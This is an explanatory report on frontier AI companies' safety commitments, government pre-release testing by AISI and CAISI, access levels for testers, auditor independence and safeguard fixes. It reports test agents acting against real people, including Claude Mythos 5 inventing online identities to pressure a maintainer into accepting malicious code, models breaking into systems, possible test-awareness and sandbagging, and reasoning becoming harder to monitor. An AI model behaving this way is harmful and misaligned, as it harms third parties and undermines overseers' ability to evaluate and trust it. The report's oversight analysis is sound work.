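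|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | Not graded | F |

Over about half a year, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Part of the decline may be because the index added military work and real-world safety incidents to its indicators. The order at the top is more dependable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the first three places in the study of the White House commitments, which used a different method.

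Among the lower-graded companies, signing the Seoul commitments was a poor predictor of grade. Alibaba never signed but did better than the signatories xAI and Mistral. Z.ai signed but didn't publish a framework, and it got the same grade as Alibaba. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' framework grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own decisions.

The grades depend more on the judges than in the other two studies. The experts could give each indicator whatever weight they liked. Several are well known for their worries about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out, and the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks. Like Wang and colleagues, it relied mainly on public information, but it also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and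 xAI didn't answer.

Mistral had still not published the full safety framework it promised in 2024. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since Meta published one while releasing open models.

### Whether the promises changed anything

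A company can keep a promise without changing its behaviour if it promised to do what it was already doing. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, began attacking its own models in 2022 and promised the White House in 2023 to do so. It would earn full marks for that promise, even though the promise made no difference. To measure the effect, researchers would have to score companies before and after they signed and compare them with similar companies that never signed. None of these scorecards does this, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

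There is good evidence that some companies promised things they were already doing. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before either summit. IBM responded to the Seoul deadline with a summary of its existing practices. All 16 White House signatories publicly described what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway.

Companies were probably responding to the Seoul deadline when they published their safety frameworks, since they published in the months before it and then stopped. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. There were 12 by mid-March 2025 and still 12 in December. Companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the Seoul commitments.

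The Gemini dispute shows that a promise can also matter by giving critics grounds to press a company. Google named its testers after 60 parliamentarians accused it in a letter of breaking its word. The letter would have been much weaker if Google had never promised to explain who helps assess its models. This kind of pressure is slow, however, and the model had been on the market for five months by the time Google named the testers.

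There is much less evidence that companies keep their promises when doing so would require a large sacrifice. The pledge to pause required the largest, and four leading companies have weakened or dropped it. Three of the four have spoken in favour of a joint pause, but the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that their offers depended on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company had offered to pause first.

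Better-written promises would at least be easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, about six months after making a commitment, on what they have done about each part of it. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its actions to its promises. The White House Accord of September 2026 could have included similar reporting for all six signatories but, like the 2023 commitments, it did not.

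## Whether testers get enough access

A company's promise to let outsiders test an unreleased model is much harder to check than a promise to publish a safety framework, because the test usually happens in private. Two disputes have made some details public. In 2024, three companies reportedly failed to give AISI the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. In September 2026, the White House asked two companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

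### The 2024 dispute

In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, reported that it had begun testing models before release and had taken on 23 technical researchers. On April 17 Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Michelle Donelan whether the institute had seen the new models that leading developers were about to launch. Donelan replied that it was testing models both before and after deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). She would not name the models, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive".

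Later that month, according to Computer Weekly, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to early testing had not yet provided it. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. London-based Google DeepMind was the exception. The newsletter's main example was Anthropic's Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model then available to the public.

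Donelan's answer and Politico's report could both be true. The institute could have been testing Google DeepMind's models before release and the other companies' models afterwards, and Donelan never told Parliament that every company was taking part.

In May, Clark's committee warned that a lack of access would "undermine the delivery of the institute's mission", Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked ministers to list the models the institute had tested and those it had been unable to get. It also wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and give its reasons. The magazine asked the technology department whether it had tested all the promised models and got no reply.

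The companies had some grounds for caution, since the institute was only a few months old and had little record of keeping an unreleased model secret. But that was a reason to agree on terms before making a promise. The Bletchley documents were too vague to determine from them whether a particular company had broken its promise.

Access improved later in 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and more than 30 by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These totals combine tests before and after release, so they don't measure how often companies kept the Bletchley promise. AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, only after its public release.

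In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers have a good reason not to mention a model that its maker hasn't announced. Once the model is released, though, disclosing whether AISI had tested it would let the public see whether the company had kept its word, while revealing very little to rivals.

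### America first

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American organisations had received the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its partners, including Anthropic. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

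AISI could still have used Claude Fable 5.1, which went on general release the same day and which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. But those safeguards block many requests that AISI's hacking and biology specialists would want to make. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. METR, an outside organization, had tested the model, but on how well it could automate AI research.

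The reason for the delay became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22.

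The administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" and that the developers were American companies. But AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release at the start of September. Either American agencies had already finished with Astra or the administration applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

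Britain had reason to want to see the models before their public release. British banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so they need the warning just as much. The US government's concern for its own networks is reasonable, but a test by AISI doesn't endanger them unless the model leaks or escapes during the test. Making AISI go second also does the most harm when a launch is close. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on sale when the request became public, so if AISI hadn't seen them by then, it had missed the chance to test them before release. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the magazine ITPro described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

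On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had decided to let companies share unreleased models with AISI again. Butcher attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan and said it also covered Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) noted that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal. AISI's later work supports the Telegraph's account. By December 1 it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, with the model's cyber safeguards disabled.

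The companies' own reluctance seems to have kept AISI out in 2024, but in 2026 the cause was a request from the US government. Even a company happy to work with AISI might have complied, because although the request had no legal force, the US had used export controls against Anthropic only three months earlier. A British law requiring access would not fully solve this problem, because an American company could then face contradictory demands from two governments.

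### What testers can learn at each level

Early access is of limited use if testers can't see enough of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, adopts a three-level scale of access proposed by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. Its levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what testers can see, whereas the AI Assurance Levels grade the reliability of a whole audit.

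The table also has a row for model versions without safeguards. These have no level of their own because a company can give testers such a version without showing them the model's inner workings.

| Access | What testers get | A question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries (AL1, or "black-box") | The model's answers and basic documentation | Can a member of the public get dangerous help from this product? |
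| Queries without safeguards | Answers from a model with its refusals or filters reduced | What could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? |
| Partial inside access (AL2, or "grey-box") | The model's raw written reasoning, the chance to retrain it, and details of its training and the company's own tests | Does the model have abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out? |
| Full inside access (AL3, or "white-box") | Model weights, the model's internal activity, training data and design documents | Why does the model behave as it does, and would it behave the same way elsewhere? |

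Testers of dangerous abilities probably benefit most from having the safeguards removed. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI ran its hacking tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI didn't need to examine the model's weights to find out whether the model could break into a network.

AL2 access helps when a model may be able to do more than its test scores show. A model that Larkfield, the invented company, has trained to avoid biology might score badly on a biology test. If testers retrain it on a few hundred examples and its score jumps, the model already had the knowledge, and anyone who stole it could retrain it the same way. The company's own test results are also useful at this level, because testers can look for gaps in them instead of repeating every test.

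Working out why a model does something takes deeper access. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Stephen Casper and others, who argue that testers limited to queries may misidentify what causes a model's answers. For example, Larkfield 3 might refuse 100 questions about a dangerous virus. A tester could conclude that it recognises dangerous biology, when it is actually reacting to the virus's name and would help anyone who used a nickname. The tester could try nicknames, but can't try everything. Someone who can examine the model's internal activity has a better chance of finding what triggers the refusal, though the methods for doing this are far from complete.

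Even the weights won't reveal how a company behaves. For that, outsiders need private company material, as METR had for its reviews of Anthropic.

No rule settles which of these levels a tester should get. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including inside access and model versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define "appropriate", so a company and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether the company had complied.

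### Why companies hold back

Security is the companies' best reason for restricting access. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Nobody can take back a model after such a leak. Hurel and colleagues also warn that a spy could steal a tester's password, or keep using an account that the company forgot to close.

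One paper rated the risks of several types of access as low, medium or high, based on published research and discussions with 39 experts. The ratings are only indicative. Permission to change a model's internals was the most dangerous, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that would affect every later user. Ordinary queries and test results were among the safest, although a competitor that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a copycat. Google supported the project, which gives it some interest in the outcome, but the paper argues against blanket restrictions.

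The security argument is weaker when companies use it to refuse all access, because a tester who only sends queries doesn't need a copy of the weights. Keeping testers out doesn't make the weights safe either. Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher described in October as AISI's former chief scientist, said the leading companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

Companies also have reason to worry about what an unprotected model might do in a tester's hands. The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests came to light on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found that in 10 of them an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 had invented online identities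 to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. A company can fairly ask how a tester will contain such a model, but it can't claim that excluding outside testers makes testing safer, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests that AISI did not run.

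Trade secrets also justify some limits. Training data and methods can help a competitor build a similar model, so it makes sense to show them to very few people. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to limit queries, because a tester who asks a model questions a month before its launch learns little about how the company made it, and most of what the tester sees will soon be available to any customer.

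### RUSI's proposals

Hurel and colleagues found that companies and evaluators negotiate access case by case, without a common vocabulary. They want everyone to use the same scale to describe access, and to match each kind of evaluation to the access it needs. Testers would then ask for no more than the job requires, and others could more easily challenge a company that described a few days of ordinary queries as a full evaluation.

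They also propose ways to make deep access safer. Testers could study the weights inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that prevents them from taking a copy away. Their passwords would expire automatically, and companies would screen staff and log testers' activity. Contracts would require testers to destroy data afterwards and to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a set number of hours. In return, researchers who acted in good faith would get legal protection.

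Most of these measures come from ordinary cybersecurity, so companies could adopt them quickly. They would make it harder for a company to say that it can't provide deep access safely. But the paper deliberately leaves "sufficient access" undefined, so a company could adopt every measure and still offer only ordinary queries. The ratings also cover only the dangers of giving testers access, not the danger of releasing a model that nobody has examined properly, so a company that relied on them alone would always find a reason to share less.

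The paper is about private evaluators, and some of its measures would need to change for government testers. For instance, if Larkfield could read the logs of every session, a weapons specialist would be reluctant to ask a question with secret wording.

### What full access would still miss

Even if a company shared everything, testers would still be short of time. AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, and the American review lasts up to 30 days. The lack of time matters most for rare behaviour. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's exercise, so the problem was easy to find once staff looked. If a model did something similar in one run out of 1,000, testers would have only about a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance, and someone would have to check the results. A product with millions of users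 might complete 1,000 tasks in minutes, so the behaviour could appear soon after release.

Testing before public release may also come too late, because companies use new models internally first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that several kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic than through customers' use. If that is right, a test timed to the public launch misses the most dangerous period. Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, but outside testers would need access at that point too. AISI has tested at least one pre-release snapshot of an Anthropic model, which shows that earlier access is practical.

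Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. An agent may notice that a simulated bank has no customers, or that every file on a computer dates from the same afternoon, and then behave better than it would in real use. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

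AISI and Anthropic have already disagreed about a case of this kind. In follow-up work after the summer's incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations differed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The answer matters because better training should carry over to real use, while good behaviour put on for a test would not.

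More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, but they can be more dangerous, as AISI found when it gave its agents internet access. With full access, testers could instead look for signs in a model's internal activity that it has recognised a test, though they would still need to know what those signs look like.

Testers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can show, for example, that an agent plans to hide a failed step from its user, which the final answer would conceal. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Raw reasoning is one of the main things that AL2 access adds, so a company that still shares all of it may be giving testers less information than it used to.

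## Whether testers are independent and their findings public

The public can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, so it has to rely on the testers. Those testers may answer to a government that wants its companies to win an AI race, or to the company that pays them. If the testers publish their methods and results, other experts can at least look for mistakes. In 2026 the American government became more secretive about its testing, and the White House Accord asked companies to hire auditors without defining what makes an auditor independent.

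### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The pause was to last while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

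The officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. An attacker might well learn something from a report that explained exactly how a model broke into a network, but CAISI could have prevented that by removing the dangerous passages.

Some Republicans also disliked the halt. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that outside researchers build on this work, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

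CAISI did publish some results after June. In July it released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated that Chinese model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model six months older. Its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out the same month. CAISI may have made these exceptions because anyone can download both models, so an attacker could learn what they do without its help. A less innocent possibility is that the administration was happy to publish unflattering results about a rival's products.

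CAISI's reports on Chinese models also became narrower. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study these subjects and publish "as appropriate". The fear of helping attackers can't explain this omission, because knowing that a chatbot repeats Beijing's views doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

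### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

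If Transformer is right about Burns, staff have reason to be nervous about writing a favourable report on an Anthropic model. The White House might reasonably have worried about a director judging a former employer, but it could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models and let him run the rest.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a story in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

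Critics fear that officials could now alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Its regular budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reported a case in which the White House had changed a finding, but CAISI now publishes so little about American models that outsiders would struggle to notice one.

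AISI isn't fully independent either. It is part of the government, depends on companies' goodwill for access to their next models, and runs a research programme that OpenAI and Microsoft help pay for. But it publishes more, including an embarrassing account of how its own test agents acted against real people. The companies' publications provide another check. Transformer noted that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

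### The unpublished framework

The White House has also kept the rules for reviewing models secret. On August 3, it announced that its voluntary framework was final but did not release the document, the measures it would use, or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The largest developers learned the details at a White House meeting the next day. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

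Suppose a start-up is about to release a closed model that is unusually good at hacking. Its managers don't know whether the model counts as state of the art, how to submit it, or whether a review would delay the launch by a month. A large competitor that attended the meeting knows the answers and can plan its launch around them. It can also tell a nervous bank that its model has been through government review, while the start-up doesn't know whether its own model would qualify for one.

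By most accounts the framework covers only closed models near the frontier, so most small developers would never need a review, which weakens the complaint. Makers of open models might even benefit from having fewer obligations, but they worry that customers will prefer products that seem "government-approved" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). So far no one has measured such an effect. Publishing the eligibility rules would be an easy way to reduce the worry.

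Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, which later sued to stop AI development. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that sharing these only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", and added that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules.

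The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. At the end of October, Cairncross's office refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

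### What could be public

Testers have good reason to keep their test questions secret, because publishing them could reveal government intelligence or help a developer train a model for the test. They may also have reason to keep the exact threshold secret, because a developer could otherwise adjust a model to score just below it. A flaw in widely used software should stay secret until its maker has fixed it.

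These reasons for secrecy don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the name of the official who decides, the deadlines, or the way to challenge a decision. Publishing those details wouldn't help anyone train a model to pass the tests, so the government could publish them and put the rest in a classified annex. Senators proposed that arrangement in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), when they asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to a model.

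Results are harder to divide into parts that can be published and parts that should be withheld, but CAISI has already shown one way to do it. For Kimi K3, NIST published the model's overall score of 32% and a chart of how many tasks it completed at each stage of developing an attack on software. Readers could see how far the model got and compare it with others without needing working attack code.

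For an American model, the government could wait until the release and then publish the dates of the review, the kinds of danger it covered, and whether the company had fixed any serious problems. By then the company would have announced the model anyway. If a serious problem remained, the government would have a reason to wait longer, since the news might attract criminals. But keeping quiet indefinitely would leave customers unaware of the danger.

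The Associated Press compared CAISI with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison supports publishing scores but not full reports, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help someone use them, while a poor crash-test result doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

Private auditors work outside the White House but depend on the companies they check. Suppose two firms offer to audit Larkfield, the invented company in the earlier examples. The first wants eight weeks, access to all the logs and private interviews with engineers. The second wants three weeks and will examine only the controls that Larkfield selects. The second is cheaper and less likely to find anything embarrassing, and the White House Accord allows Larkfield to choose it. The first firm may then ask for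 less next time, so audits can become weaker without anyone lying.

Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, describes a related problem. An auditor that helped design a company's controls would be reluctant to report that they had failed. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start, explain how they manage conflicts of interest, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. A report should also state what the auditor didn't examine, so that customers don't mistake a check of one filter for approval of the whole company.

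Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms sell this kind of work and would probably gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. Their argument is still plausible, because a thorough audit costs more, and without common standards a company that pays for one has little way to prove that its audit is better than a rival's.

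No official body accredits auditors of frontier AI companies. The accord sets no qualifications for them and doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. Illinois has gone further in its new law, but the federal government has not. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as described by Transformer, would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and would have it license the organisations that audit models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

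Licensing would help exclude incompetent firms. But if CAISI's leaders report to the White House, an auditor that criticised a company the president favoured might fear losing its licence. The licensing body would need some protection from political pressure, such as fixed terms for its leaders and published reasons for every refusal.

### Rules from financial auditing

Financial auditors have the same basic conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore risked losing a large source of income if it challenged Enron's accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year.

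Several of the rules that now apply to American listed companies could work for AI audits with little change.

| Problem | Rule in financial auditing | Possible rule for AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Managers choose a friendly auditor | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | The accord's board committee does the same |
| The auditor sells other services | The auditor may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems | The auditor may not build the safeguards or monitoring it examines |
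| The auditor gets too close to the client | The partner in charge must hand over after five years | The lead assessor must hand over, perhaps sooner |
| Auditors hope for a job with the client | A firm can't audit a company if one of its top finance executives worked on that audit in the past year | The same waiting period for senior safety and research jobs |
| The company dismisses a critical auditor | The company must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements | The same announcement, with secret details removed |
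| Nobody checks the auditor | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms | A similar body inspects AI auditors |

The companies could adopt the first five rules without waiting for Congress. The rule on hiring is probably the most urgent, because the accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors a month before the target date for their board committees to meet. Executives will probably choose the auditor at some of these companies. The board committee could at least review the contract at its first meeting and replace the auditor if the terms are too narrow.

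Announcing dismissals would also give auditors some bargaining power. If Larkfield had to tell the public that its auditor had left after a disagreement about the alarm records, it would be more reluctant to force the auditor out.

Other parts of the financial system will be harder to copy. A large accounting firm has so many clients that it can usually afford to lose one, but a specialist with two frontier companies as clients might lose half its income if one left. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. This would remove most of the commercial pressure, but it would also let officials assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company and a strict one to its rival.

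Financial auditors can also check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. An auditor with no ties to Larkfield could count how often its filter failed, but would still have to decide how many failures are too many. Without agreed standards, even an honest, independent auditor's conclusion will depend heavily on personal judgement.

Even mature rules on auditors' independence don't always work. Ernst & Young approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020, although Europe had strengthened its own independence rules by then. The financial rules are a sensible minimum for AI, but they don't guarantee that an auditor will notice a determined deception.

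### The dismissals at OpenAI

An independent auditor also needs employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three denied mishandling information.

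OpenAI replied on October 9 that its investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody had explained further. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.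 He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may need to discipline an employee who shares trade secrets or security details, even with an evaluator it trusts, and they can break a rule while acting in good faith. But OpenAI hasn't shown publicly that this happened, and Korbak's account, if accurate, would worry anyone whose job includes answering an evaluator's questions.

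The researchers worried that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. That fear could damage later investigations, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Suppose Larkfield's auditor knows about nine days on which an engineer switched off an alarm, and asks whether there were others. One engineer remembers a tenth day but isn't sure she is allowed to mention it. She will probably refer the question to a manager, and the auditor may never get an answer.

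Companies could reduce the risk by agreeing on rules with the evaluator before the work begins. The rules should state which subjects employees may discuss freely, which documents need the company's approval and how quickly it must give that approval. They should also protect employees who answer honestly within those limits. American rules bar executives from coercing or misleading financial auditors. A similar ban would protect AI evaluators from false answers, but employees would still need protection against retaliation.

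### Who writes the standards

Under the accord and through CAISI, companies will help to write the standards for their own safety work. The risk is that they will propose standards they already meet. If Larkfield's alarms work on 95% of days, its engineers may recommend 95% as the minimum. An auditor could then correctly report that Larkfield complies, even though a better system might reach 99% at modest cost.

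Auditors have their own interests here. The minimum qualifications Desai calls for would suit established firms like Schellman. METR staff contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues that proposed an AI auditing profession, and METR would be an obvious candidate for that work.

Defenders of the companies' role reply that few others know enough. An outsider might demand a control that doesn't work on the newest models, or overlook a danger that only the people training them have seen. This is a stronger reason to consult the companies than to let them decide. Some of the necessary expertise exists outside the companies. For example, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, is CAISI's head of AI safety. Former employees may still have shares or friends at a company, so they would need to sell the shares and disclose other ties.

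Under a fairer arrangement, companies would submit their evidence and proposals in writing and publish as much of them as security allows, and an independent board would then decide. If the board chose the 95% figure, readers could see whether anyone besides Larkfield had recommended it.

The United States made a similar change to auditing after Enron. Until then, the accountants' professional association had written the auditing standards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that power to a new oversight board. Congress wanted accounting expertise on the board but didn't want the profession to control it, so it reserved exactly two of the five seats for current or former certified public accountants.

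## Whether testing changes what companies release

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a company act on a test result. Companies have still fixed many weaknesses that government testers found in their safeguards, in at least one case within a day. There is much less public evidence that a government test has delayed or stopped a release. The best-known changes to launches in 2026 followed a company's own tests, another company's research or a request from the White House.

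### Weaknesses that companies fixed

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two institutes had found in their systems.

The most serious example in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerned ChatGPT Agent, which operates computers and websites for its users. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but later found a way around them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked the released version, so the flaws had apparently already reached customers.

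AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025, it attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules and retrain some of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still break them, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same methods.

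Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes early versions of the filters it uses to detect attempts to get around its safeguards. The institutes tested these at various times, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses that the company patched. One attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards rather than just blocking it. This was probably the most valuable result, because a redesign may also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic didn't say how long any of the fixes took.

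The companies chose which examples to publish, and both gain from looking cooperative, but the institutes supported their accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred to "concrete security improvements", and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given its testers in-depth access. Neither announcement included figures on how much harder the safeguards had become to break.

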